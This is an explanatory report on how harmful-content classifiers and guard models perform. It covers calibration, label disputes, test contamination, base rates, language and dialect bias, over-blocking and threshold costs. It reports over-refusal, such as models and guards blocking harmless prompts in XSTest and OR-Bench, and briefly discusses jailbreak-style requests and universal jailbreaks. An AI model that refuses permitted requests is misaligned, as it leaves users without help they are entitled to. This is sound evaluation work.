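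Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. Temperature scaling divides the gap between a model's two logits by a constant, which the developer chooses using labelled examples. A gap of 6, for example, gives a probability of 0.998, which falls to 0.73 if the constant is 6. Hu's best constants ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The correction keeps the scores in the same order and leaves every decision at a threshold of 0.5 unchanged, so it doesn't make the classifier better at telling harmful text from harmless.

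How well a model ranks its decisions by confidence matters when people review the uncertain ones. If a person checks the half in which the model is least confident, the remaining half should have a lower error rate. For Qwen2.5, a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters, the error rate fell from 13.6% on all items to 4.4% on the remaining half. For OLMo 2 it fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, so reviewers would have missed many of the errors.

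Calibration also affects how well a threshold works on new traffic. A developer who wants to block requests that are at least 80% likely to be harmful can set a threshold of 0.8 if the scores are calibrated. If they aren't, the developer has to find a threshold by testing values on a labelled sample, and the result may suit only that sample. Overconfident scores cluster near 0 and 1. If the threshold is 0.98, a slight change in how users write can push many harmless requests from 0.97 to 0.99, so that they are blocked.

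Even a calibrated score can overstate the chance of harm when harmful requests are rarer than in the test. Suppose half of a test set is harmful, and four out of five items that score 0.8 are harmful. If only 1% of live traffic is harmful, there are 99 harmless requests for every harmful one. If the two kinds of request otherwise look the same as in the test, the odds of harm at a score of 0.8 fall from 4:1 to 4:99, which is a probability of about 4%. Developers therefore need to check their thresholds on labelled samples of their own traffic.

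The guard model from Oblakov and colleagues flags a text whenever "unsafe" is more likely than "safe", and the false-positive rate of this fixed rule varied widely between test sets. It wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless answers in one Russian test set, 19.3% in Aegis 2.0, and 56.3% (40 of 71) in a third set that the team held back until the model was finished. Most of the harmless answers in the third set were unusual because they showed a chatbot staying in character after a jailbreak attempt, so that result is a stress test and doesn't predict the error rate in normal use.

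### Disputed labels

A classifier can also lose points because the test's label is wrong or follows a different policy. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors that a version of their model made on public test sets. They concluded that 66.6% were genuine mistakes by the model, 19.4% involved wrong labels and 18.1% involved disagreements over policy. Some errors fell into more than one group. The researchers applied their own policy and had an interest in blaming the labels, so these shares are only a rough guide.

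Hu's check of the labels in Safety-Flag supports the same conclusion about Aegis. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, relabelled 25 items from each of six sets without seeing the original labels. Hu measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The models' agreement with the original labels was 0.89 and 0.87 across all six sets but only 0.68 and 0.61 on Aegis, although they agreed with each other there at 0.91. The sample is small, since each model disagreed with only four or five of the 25 Aegis labels, and the two models may share a bias. Even so, a guard that judged as they do would be marked wrong on those items.

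Human labellers also disagree. Oblakov and colleagues cite about 74% agreement for Aegis's labels and a kappa, a similar measure of agreement, of 0.55 to 0.72 for WildGuard's. Combining several people's labels removes some of this noise, but the remaining uncertainty is probably larger than many gaps between guards. For example, the difference between WildGuard's 88.0% and GLiGuard's 87.7% on requests is too small to justify choosing one over the other.

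### Training on the test

A guard trained on test items may have memorized their labels. Oblakov and colleagues checked their own training data against the test sets and found that at least 21.3% of the Aegis 2.0 requests and 3.2% of ToxicChat overlapped with it. They also warn that a recent Nvidia guard's training data comes partly from Aegis 2.0. That guard scored highest on Aegis 2.0 requests among the 15 they compared, though only by about a point.

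Training data that resembles a test can raise a guard's score even when it contains none of the test items. WildGuard and GLiGuard were both trained on WildGuard's training collection, which has the same kind of prompts and labels as WildGuardTest. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists other guards trained on the Aegis or BeaverTails collections. High scores on the matching tests show that these guards learned a particular policy well, but not that they can recognise harm in general.

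Developers can also use a test set to guide training without training on it directly. Lenin and colleagues studied their first version's mistakes on the six answer sets and wrote new training examples to correct them. They checked that no test item or near copy got into the training data. The model's average F1 rose from 72.8% to 83.6%. Much of this gain may be real improvement, but some may be specific to these tests because the team chose training examples based on the model's mistakes on them.

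The choice of threshold also affects the scores. Lenin and colleagues chose theirs using the same six sets they tested on. When they instead chose thresholds on half of each set and tested on the other half, the average fell only slightly, to 83.3%. But they also found that a separate threshold for each set would have added about three points, far more than their lead over the larger Qwen3Guard models, which was less than a tenth of a point. A company that runs one filter on all its traffic can't switch thresholds this way, because it doesn't know which test set a request resembles.

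Papers also differ in how they calculate F1. Some report it for harmful items only, and others average it with the F1 for harmless items. On one set of 945 answers, Oblakov and colleagues' guard scored 67.1% by the first method and 82.1% by the second. Only 6.5% of those answers were harmful, so it was easy to score well on the harmless ones. With a second version of the testing software, the guard scored 75.6% by the first method, mainly because it made 15 fewer false positives.

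### Far more harm than in real use

About half of the items in most of these test sets are harmful, but harmful items are far rarer in live traffic. This difference can change which guard scores best. At the error rates from Safety-Flag, WildGuard would have an F1 of about 88% and Llama Guard 3 about 77% on a test set where half the items were harmful. If only 1% were harmful, the same error rates would produce an F1 of 12% for WildGuard and 20% for Llama Guard 3. WildGuard would still catch more of the harmful items, but about 94% of its flags would be wrong, compared with 88% for Llama Guard 3.

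Both guards probably do better on live traffic than this calculation suggests. Test designers often choose harmless items that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, while most real requests are about homework, code or recipes. Bielik Guard, for example, wrongly flagged only about 1% of real user prompts.

Hu suggests choosing a classifier by the expected cost of its errors:

cost = share harmless × false positive rate + share harmful × miss rate × cost of a miss

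Which model is best depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false positive. If the two are equally bad and 5% of items are harmful, OLMo 2 is the best of the six general-purpose models, even though it missed more than half of the harmful items. If a miss is ten times as bad, the larger Qwen2.5, which missed 8.7%, is the best.

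## Which kinds of harm and which languages do they miss?

Classifiers miss some kinds of harm far more often than others. Wróbel and colleagues report results by category for Bielik Guard, their small Polish classifier, on 4,590 texts. They counted a text as belonging to a category if at least 60% of its raters chose it. The table shows the larger version's scores. AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random text from the category above a random text outside it, so 50% is no better than guessing. Unlike F1, AUC doesn't fall just because a category is rare.

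| Category | Share of texts | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 13.0% | 91.5% | 99.3% |
| Self-harm | 11.6% | 87.9% | 99.2% |
| Vulgar language | 6.0% | 75.0% | 97.7% |
| Crime | 4.5% | 71.6% | 97.1% |
| Hate and aggression | 14.4% | 66.7% | 93.4% |

Hate has the lowest score on both measures even though it is the most common category, so a shortage of examples probably isn't the reason. The researchers suggest that hate is harder to classify because it is subjective and depends on context.

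### Harm without harmful words

Slurs, threats and graphic sexual descriptions usually contain words that are rare in harmless text. Readers have to infer other kinds of harm from the meaning. For example, the ToxiGen test set includes the statement "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur or swear word. In Hu's tests, Gemma 2 and Mistral flagged it, but OLMo 2 did not.

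Hu's results show that general-purpose models have difficulty separating such statements from harmless ones. The table compares ToxiGen with XSTest, whose harmful items are mostly direct requests.

| Model | Miss rate, XSTest | Miss rate, ToxiGen | False positive rate, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0% | 2% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0% | 28% | 12% |
| Mistral (7B) | 0% | 0% | 61% |
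| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0% | 1% | 94% |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 16% | 72% | 1% |

Mistral and Llama 3.1 caught nearly all the hateful statements in ToxiGen, but mostly by flagging anything about a minority group. Both flagged a harmless sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. Only the largest model kept the rates of missed hateful statements and wrongly flagged harmless ones both below 20%.

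Training can produce both errors. Suppose a training set has 100 hateful comments, 80 of which contain a slur, and 1,000 harmless ones, five of which contain a slur. A classifier that flags every slur and nothing else has 80% recall and 94% precision, for an F1 of 86.5%. But it misses all 20 hateful comments without a slur and flags all five harmless comments with one. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the examples. Flagging slurs removes most of those errors, and the few that remain have little influence on what the model learns next.

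Real training data is often skewed in this way. According to *IF-GUIDE* (2025), the open toxicity classifier Detoxify learned mostly from explicit examples. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests, says the ToxiGen dataset exposed toxicity classifiers' heavy reliance on mentions of minority groups, which made them miss subtle hate and flag harmless remarks.

Guard models can also miss hate that is implied. *HatePrototypes* (2025) reports that the 3-billion-parameter BLOOMz-Guard did worse than a smaller Llama Guard on posts that often rely on implied stereotypes. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even GPT-4o, a far more capable model from 2024, often misread hate expressed through metaphor.

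Some harmful messages can't be identified from their text alone. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives the example of a message asking a child not to tell their mother about "our chats", which could come from an adult grooming the child or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. Even a classifier that interprets the words correctly can't distinguish the two cases from this message alone.

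Veiled references to self-harm raise the same problem. Someone who writes that they have found a new home for their dog and paid off their debts may be moving abroad or planning suicide. Bielik Guard's F1 of 87.9% on self-harm doesn't show how it would handle such a message, because Wróbel and colleagues don't report explicit and veiled cases separately.

### Crime in professional language

A request for help with a crime may contain only ordinary professional terms. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk. Someone who asks how to hide large haircuts may want to mislead investors, but a classifier may miss this if it hasn't learned the financial meaning.

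This example comes from *ExpGuard*, in which researchers from the Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank present a guard model for finance, medicine and law. They built its specialised data in four steps:

1. They collected technical terms from Wikipedia and removed the names of people, organisations and countries. GPT-4o then removed terms with little connection to harm, and three people voted on the rest. This left 2,646 terms: 989 from finance, 1,012 from medicine and 645 from law.
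2. GPT-4o wrote harmful requests using each term, with a Wikipedia summary as background. The team also turned Wikipedia articles into harmless requests on similar subjects.
3. An older Mistral model, which was more willing to comply with harmful requests, wrote answers. A newer Google model wrote refusals.
4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max each explained their reasoning and assigned the text to one of 13 categories of harm or labelled it harmless. The team kept a text only if at least two models chose exactly the same label and that label matched what the text was meant to be.

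The team chose labelling models from three companies to reduce the risk that they would all misread the same term. The training set has 56,653 items, including 19,907 from the three specialised fields. The rest are real chatbot conversations and examples from existing safety datasets.

The test set has 2,275 items: 964 financial, 771 medical and 540 legal. Several of the researchers who had worked in banking checked the financial labels and agreed very closely with the models (kappa of 0.89 for requests and 0.98 for answers). No medical or legal experts checked the other labels.

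The table compares average F1 on public test sets with F1 on this specialised one.

| Classifier | Requests, public | Requests, specialised | Answers, public | Answers, specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard (7B) | 85.7% | 93.3% | 78.5% | 92.7% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 84.2% | 84.4% | 78.8% | 77.4% |
| Aegis, stricter version (7B) | 75.5% | 82.9% | 65.3% | 87.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 78.9% | 71.1% | 66.8% | 84.2% |
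| ShieldGemma (9B) | 68.4% | 17.3% | 58.0% | 9.3% |
| Microsoft Azure | 48.1% | 14.1% | 30.7% | 2.6% |
| OpenAI moderation | 36.7% | 0.5% | 33.4% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 32.3% | 0.3% | 14.5% | 0.6% |

General guard models don't all do worse on technical language. WildGuard's scores barely changed, and Aegis did better on the specialised test than on the public ones. ShieldGemma and the three commercial services caught very little, though their policies probably explain much of this. ExpGuard's categories include fraud and unqualified professional advice, which neither Perspective nor ShieldGemma covers.

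WildGuard did worst on medical answers, with an F1 of 62.8%, compared with 82.4% for finance and 83.1% for law. In one of the researchers' examples, the answer explains how to give a patient an intravenous feeding solution by the wrong route. The answer reads like ordinary medical advice, so only someone with medical knowledge is likely to notice the danger.

The researchers also retrained ExpGuard without the specialised examples. Its F1 on specialised requests fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, close to WildGuard's score, so these examples account for most of its lead there. But its F1 on answers fell only from 92.7% to 92.0%, so learning technical terms explains little of its 15-point lead over WildGuard on answers. Some of that lead may come from similarities in how the team produced the training and test data.

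Some of the labels are also debatable. The team acknowledges that making a risk-free profit by betting on both sides of an event with different bookmakers isn't always illegal, but labelled a question about it as harmful.

### Polish and Arabic

Classifiers can also miss harm, or flag harmless text, because of the language. Wróbel and colleagues compared Bielik Guard with other classifiers on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users. Annotators checked every prompt that any of the classifiers had flagged, judging it under each classifier's own policy. The published rates imply roughly these numbers:

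| Classifier | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard (0.1B) | 66 | 19 | 77.65% | 0.63% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard (0.1B) | 65 | 141 | 31.55% | 4.70% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 44 | 279 | 13.62% | 9.30% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 66 | 515 | 11.36% | 17.17% |

Bielik Guard and Qwen3Guard flagged about the same number of harmful prompts, but Qwen3Guard also flagged about 500 more harmless ones. They may not have flagged the same harmful prompts, since Qwen3Guard has nine categories and Bielik Guard has five. The annotators didn't check prompts that every classifier had let through, so the test can't show how many harmful prompts each one missed. It also included only the smallest Qwen3Guard, and larger versions may do better.

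HerBERT-PL-Guard, another Polish classifier of the same size, was trained partly on translated English data. Bielik Guard was trained on texts originally written in Polish, including prompts like those in the test, which people had sent to Polish chatbots. This training data probably helped it avoid false alarms, though its narrower policy may also have helped.

*FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) describes a filter for Arabic and English built by researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. They trained it on 468,000 pairs of prompts and answers, which a panel of language models had scored from 1 to 5 for harmlessness. Most of this data was originally in English, and the team used Google Translate for the Arabic versions because language models often refuse to translate unsafe text.

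They tested FanarGuard and other guards on five public sets of answers, in English and in Arabic translation. The table shows average F1.

| Guard | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 86% | 57% |
| MD-Judge (7B) | 85% | 29% |
| FanarGuard (2B) | 84% | 82% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 81% | 76% |
| PolyGuard (8B) | 79% | 83% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 68% | 63% |

The two best guards in English, WildGuard and MD-Judge, had the lowest scores in Arabic. The multilingual PolyGuard did slightly better than FanarGuard in Arabic but worse in English. FanarGuard led among the smallest models, where its 0.4-billion-parameter version scored 81% in Arabic and a PolyGuard of similar size scored 71%.

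### Missing data, translated tests and local norms

A guard may do badly in a language because it was trained on little data in that language. This probably explains much of WildGuard's drop in performance in Arabic. Fatehkia and colleagues suggest that Llama Guard 3's performance dropped less because its base model handles more languages.

Training data from a related language can help. *CREST* (2025) compared classifiers trained on Hindi, Kannada or Sindhi by testing each in 15 languages of the Indian subcontinent. Classifiers trained on a language with plenty of data worked better in the other languages than those trained on a language with little data.

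But broader training doesn't help every language equally. Sabadin and colleagues tested whether five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two recent multilingual guards, could separate harmful messages from similar-looking harmless ones in 11 languages. The systems did worse than a typical native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

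Their Arabic result is much worse than PolyGuard's 83% or FanarGuard's 82%, probably because the tests measure different things. A translated test checks whether a guard recognises harmful text first written in English, so it contains little local slang and few insults that exist only in Arabic.

Translation can also change a text's meaning. People who checked more than 200 of FanarGuard's translated training examples rated the translations 4.49 out of 5 on average, but one had turned "euthanasia" into "medical abortion". The *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) warns that translated tests add errors and lose cultural relevance. It cites a comparison of general knowledge tests in which a test written in Korean correlated more closely with people's ranking of models (0.94) than one translated into Korean (0.86).

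Results from tests written in the local language are hard to compare across languages. According to *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), one 12-language dataset includes some prompts written by native speakers, but these have no matching versions in the other languages. If a guard scores lower on them, researchers can't easily tell whether the language or the subject is harder.

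English scores are a poor substitute for testing in other languages. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test designed for African languages, every family of models scored highest in English. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 97.26% in English, but the researchers warn that such results don't carry over to languages with little data.

Even a perfect translation doesn't resolve disagreements over what is acceptable. Fatehkia and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that says frog meat is generally safe to eat and a delicacy. The answer passes an ordinary safety check but conflicts with dietary norms in many Arab societies. Their filter, FanarGuard, therefore also scores each answer on how well it fits those norms, and developers can set a separate threshold for that score.

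The team tested this score on 1,448 answers to 1,008 questions, most of them from conversations where users had complained about the chatbot's answer. Three annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5. The largest version of FanarGuard differed from their average by 0.79 points, while each annotator differed from the average of the other two by 0.80. But FanarGuard's correlation was lower, at 0.54 compared with 0.64 for the annotators. Its scores may be close to the average rating partly because they avoid the extremes. The annotators often disagreed on questions that are also contested within Arab societies, so more Arabic training data wouldn't provide a single correct answer.

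### Dialects and reclaimed slurs

A classifier can also misjudge a dialect even when it has plenty of data for the language. Sabadin and colleagues recount a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The same year, Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found racial bias in all of them. The labels were part of the cause. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap's team told them which dialect it was probably written in.

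Classifiers have also wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 test in which four hate-speech classifiers passed only about 18% to 40% of harmless posts containing reclaimed slurs. The same classifiers passed almost all harmless posts containing ordinary swearing. This fits the invented example above, because ordinary swearing is common in harmless training text and reclaimed slurs are not.

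Newer guards still have this problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested OpenAI's moderation model, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and four general-purpose models on 300 social media posts. Each post contained one of three slurs and was labelled by at least five members of the affected community. No system reliably agreed with the community's judgement, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. The moderation models did not consistently do better than the general-purpose ones.

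Policy wording doesn't fully explain the errors. ShieldGemma's hate policy names racial slurs, which may encourage it to flag them in any context. But Llama Guard 3's policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race, which doesn't cover slurs used with pride or affection. When Chance and Chang gave the models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, the models' explanations changed more than their decisions.

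The comparison is somewhat unfair to the guards. The annotators judged each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group, while the guards were given only the text. Chance and Chang also counted every "unsafe" output from Llama Guard 3 as classifying the slur as derogatory, even though the guard could have flagged the post for another reason, such as sexual content.

There is less evidence on how current guards treat dialect itself. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites findings that harm classifiers still disproportionately flag text resembling African American English, and that this dialect makes up at most 0.18% of documents in major training datasets. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) didn't test filters, but it found a related bias in reward models, which score answers to help train other language models. These were about 4% less accurate at predicting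 people's preferences when the text was in African American English.

A developer could reduce these false alarms by raising the threshold for flagging text as hate, but Sabadin and colleagues point out that this would also let through more abuse aimed at speakers of the same dialect.

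## How often are harmless requests blocked?

Seriously harmful requests are so rare on most services that even an accurate filter can be wrong about nearly everything it flags. Suppose that 10 in every million requests ask for help with something like building a weapon, though the true figure depends on the service and its policy. Suppose also that the filter has a recall of 95% and flags 0.05% of traffic, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues report for Anthropic's final system. Out of a million requests, it would flag 500, of which 9 or 10 would be harmful, so its precision would be about 2%.

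The table repeats the calculation with harmful requests 100 times as common, at 0.1% of all requests. Markov and colleagues found that close to that share of OpenAI's traffic involved self-harm. The false positive rate stays at 0.049%, so the flag rate rises only because more requests are harmful.

| Per million requests | 10 harmful | 1,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 9.5 | 950 |
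| Harmless requests flagged | 490.5 | 490 |
| All requests flagged | 500 | 1,440 |
| Flag rate | 0.05% | 0.144% |
| Precision | 1.9% | 66% |

If each flag came from a different user and the company banned them all, in the first case it would ban about 52 innocent users for every harmful one. In the second, a third of the banned users would be innocent. A single flag may justify withholding one answer, since a mistake there does little harm, but it is weak grounds for closing an account.

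A toxicologist who asks similar questions every day may trigger the same false positive every day, so waiting for a second flag before banning a user prevents fewer mistaken bans than it would if the errors were independent. A company that wants to ban people fairly therefore needs someone to read the flagged conversations.

### What the flag rate leaves out

A production flag rate is an upper limit on the share of traffic that a filter wrongly blocks, because some flags are correct. Nearly all of the 0.05% in the first case above is error, compared with only about a third of the 0.144% in the second. The company can't tell which case it is in until people label a sample of the flagged requests.

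The flag rate is also an average over all users. Suppose toxicologists send 1,000 of the million requests in the first case, and 200 of the 500 flagged requests are theirs. The filter then flags 20% of their requests and 0.03% of everyone else's, while the overall rate is still 0.05%.

False positive rates in tests also vary by kind of use. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) presents a detector that tracks how a request changes a language model's internal activations from layer to layer. Across seven sets of harmless prompts, its average false positive rate was below 1.5%. It flagged none of the coding or school maths problems, but between 2.9% and 6.1% of the everyday instructions in a collection called Alpaca, depending on the language model. A service that used this detector would rarely block a programmer's harmless requests, but it might block one in every few dozen from someone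 using it for general writing.

Differences between groups of people are harder to find in published tests. Hu acknowledges that Safety-Flag has no breakdown by group or dialect, so its false positive rates can't show whether the classifiers flag some users' harmless text more often than others'.

### Prompts that only sound dangerous

*XSTest* (2023) is the best-known test of over-blocking. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues designed it to measure language models' own refusals, after reports that some models refused clearly safe prompts because the wording resembled an unsafe request or the topic was sensitive. Such a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, for example. The test has 250 safe prompts of ten types, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, so a model can't do well by answering everything. Developers of harmful-content classifiers now also use it to measure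 false positives.

A single word can get a harmless request blocked. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) includes a request for four synonyms for "happy" that the writer can "murder" in an essay's opening paragraph. Latent Guard, a monitor that reads a language model's internal activations, flagged this request when run on Llama 3, although Llama 3 itself answered it. Gemma 3 itself refused the request, calling the word "murder" concerning.

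OR-Bench is another set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five guard models on both sets, on Alpaca, and on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The table shows the share of items each guard flagged. Lower is better, at least in the first four columns.

| Guard | XSTest requests | XSTest answers | OR-Bench requests | Alpaca requests | WildChat requests |
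|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 12.9% | 1.8% | 7.7% | 0.43% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming (8B) | 10.5% | 0.8% | 4.5% | 0.39% | 10.0% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 1.1% | 0.4% | 8.6% | 0.62% | 5.5% |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 3.8% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 0.55% | 15.0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 7.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.24% | 10.3% |

The guards rarely flagged Alpaca's instructions, and four of the five flagged far fewer of XSTest's answers than of its requests. This supports the earlier finding that output filters block harmless material less often than input filters do. Lin and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, which counts "controversial" text as unsafe, so a developer who allowed such text would see fewer false positives.

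The WildChat figures are best treated as flag rates rather than false-positive rates, because some of the flags may be correct. The paper presents this traffic as benign but doesn't explain how the team removed harmful conversations.

General-purpose models given a simple instruction can flag far more harmless prompts like these than guards do. In Hu's tests, the six open models flagged between 9% and 97% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and five flagged at least 21%.

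Results also depend heavily on which prompts the tester chooses. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for running language models, compares two of its developers' own guards with public ones. On a subset of roughly 1,000 OR-Bench prompts that language models find especially hard, two smaller versions of Qwen3Guard flagged 72.7% and 82.2%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 90.5%. The developers' guards flagged 7.2% and 14.9%. On PHTest, another set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the three public guards flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%, and the larger of the developers' guards flagged 9.8%. Some prompts in the hard subset are probably borderline, so part of the gap may come from different policies on what to flag.

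*HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard rejected only 2.2% of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts. It also reports that GradSafe, another detector, rejected 0.2% of them, whereas Lin and colleagues report 5.9% for GradSafe on OR-Bench. The two teams may have used different prompts or settings, so an OR-Bench score is of little use without the subset and setup behind it.

### Plain requests and odd-looking ones

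Filters do much better on plainly harmless requests. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems, including guards and general-purpose models. Qwen3Guard caught the largest share of harmful requests, 94.9%, and flagged none of 300 plainly harmless ones. Two general-purpose models caught slightly fewer harmful requests, 93.5% and 92.9%, and wrongly flagged 0.3% and 1.7% of the harmless ones. The five systems that did best at checking answers flagged between 0% and 6.9% of harmless answers.

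A filter that flags none of 300 harmless test requests may still block too many in live traffic. A filter with an actual false positive rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of getting that result, yet it would wrongly flag about 10,000 of every million harmless requests. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 harmless requests without a single flag.

Waibl and colleagues also tested the systems on harmless requests worded and formatted like jailbreaks. Specialised jailbreak detectors wrongly flagged a median of about 50% of these, compared with 14.2% for general-purpose models. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95.3% of the real jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless imitations. The researchers conclude that such detectors react more to how a request is worded and formatted than to its purpose.

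Newer general-purpose models mostly flagged fewer of the harmless requests that imitated jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of them and Sonnet 4.5 flagged 25.6%, though both caught about the same share of real jailbreaks. A service for security researchers or fiction writers will probably receive harmless requests in this form, but a shopping assistant may never receive one.

### Setting the threshold by cost

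It is hard to train a classifier to catch more harm without also blocking more harmless requests. Oblakov and colleagues added new training data to their guard six times and changed its training objective once. These changes repeatedly made the guard catch more disguised harmful requests but block more disguised harmless ones, or did the reverse. The guard's overall false positive rate was 26.8%, on tests that include some especially difficult harmless text, and its miss rate was 15.6%.

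The developer therefore has to decide how many harmless requests to block for each harmful one caught. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, B the cost of blocking a harmless request and M the cost of missing a harmful one. If correct decisions cost nothing, blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B and letting the request through has an expected cost of p × M. Blocking is cheaper when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × B, which gives the threshold with the lowest expected cost:

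threshold = B ÷ (B + M)

Zaratiana and colleagues fixed GLiGuard's threshold at 0.5 for every category of harm. If its scores were calibrated, that threshold would be right only if blocking a harmless request, such as one for a recipe, were as bad as missing a harmful one, such as one about weapons.

In a children's tutor that screens for rude language, a missed insult may upset a child, but an adult can deal with it afterwards. If the filter wrongly blocks a question about a war or puberty, the child misses part of a lesson and, if young, may not know how to rephrase the question. In a general chatbot that screens for weapons, a missed request could contribute to many deaths, while a chemist whose harmless question is blocked can usually find the answer elsewhere. The base rates in the table are invented, as are the values for how harmful each error is.

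| | Tutor, rude language | Chatbot, weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss, relative to a false positive | 4 | 10,000 |
| Threshold, as a probability of harm | 20% | 0.01% |
| Assumed share of requests that are harmful | 1% | 0.001% |
| Same threshold, as a score calibrated on a half-harmful test | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The chatbot's developer blocks requests that are 99.9% likely to be harmless. Blocking them provides a safety margin, so that fewer harmful requests are missed. The tutor's developer allows requests with the same odds. If the tutor also screens for self-harm, it needs a much lower threshold for that category, and perhaps a gentler action than a refusal, such as alerting a responsible adult. A false positive would then do less harm, so the threshold could be lower still.

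The last row of the table adjusts for the rarity of harm in live traffic. When only 10 requests in a million are harmful, a score of 0.91 corresponds to a real probability of harm of only about 0.01%. The two scores are similar even though the two developers accept very different risks, because missing a weapons request does far more harm but such requests are also far rarer.

Lin and colleagues' filter, PGuard, has a separate threshold for each of 29 categories. In one version, a request needs a score of 65% to count as a dangerous-weapons request but only 10% to count as cyberbullying. The team calibrated these thresholds on labelled examples. A developer who weighed the harm from each kind of error would probably want the weapons threshold to be among the lowest, although scores in different categories may not be directly comparable.

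The examples used to set a threshold also affect which harmless requests are blocked. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* also tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. When the researchers set its threshold using only harmless prompts that sounded alarming, the probe flagged some harmless jailbreak-style requests that it let through when they used a broader mixture of prompts.

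A second classifier can remove some false positives without changing the first one's threshold. PGuard flagged 0.215% of the answers to Alpaca's instructions. When a slower guard that reasons about each case reviewed the flagged answers, the share blocked fell to 0.056%. The slower guard reviews only what PGuard flags, so it can't catch harmful answers that PGuard misses.

### Small error rates over long sessions

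An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and a filter may check every one. If the false positive rate per step is f and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in n steps is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A false positive that a chat user can fix by rephrasing may stop an agent that is working unattended. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.43% of an agent's steps, the rate at which Qwen3Guard flagged Alpaca requests, the chance of at least one false positive over 200 harmless steps would be about 58%. At 0.05% per step, it would still be about 10%. To keep it to 1%, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 20,000 harmless steps.

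A similar problem arises within a single streamed answer, because a filter that scores every token has hundreds of chances to make a mistake. Lenin and colleagues therefore set the base version of their guard to flag an answer only after one score of at least 0.91 or three in a row of at least 0.86, rather than using a single threshold of 0.5.

The 58% is an illustration, not a forecast. Real errors cluster by subject, so a session on ordinary accounting might never trigger the filter, while one on analysing computer viruses might trigger it repeatedly. Fewer sessions are therefore interrupted, but those sessions are interrupted more often. Waibl and colleagues did not test agents or live traffic.

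*Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) measures how over-blocking affects groups of language models that discuss problems together. One guard, Qwen3Guard, blocked none of the harmless discussions on any of six problem sets. Another, a general language model acting as a judge, blocked between 17% and 54% of them. On coding problems it blocked 51%, which reduced the group's accuracy by 24.4 percentage points.

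## How do the filters on the most capable models work, and how did they fare in testing?

The filters on the most capable models focus on a few subjects where misuse could do enormous harm, mainly chemical and biological weapons and, more recently, cyberattacks. They run on the developer's own servers, so they can use the protected model's internal activations, which an outside guard model can't. Anthropic and OpenAI now both use cascades, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that needs more.

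Anthropic started with the system that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2025. It was designed mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain. The team reasoned that an amateur trying to make a weapon needs detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions and can't tell when an answer is wrong, so a jailbreak that works on one question in ten would be of little use.

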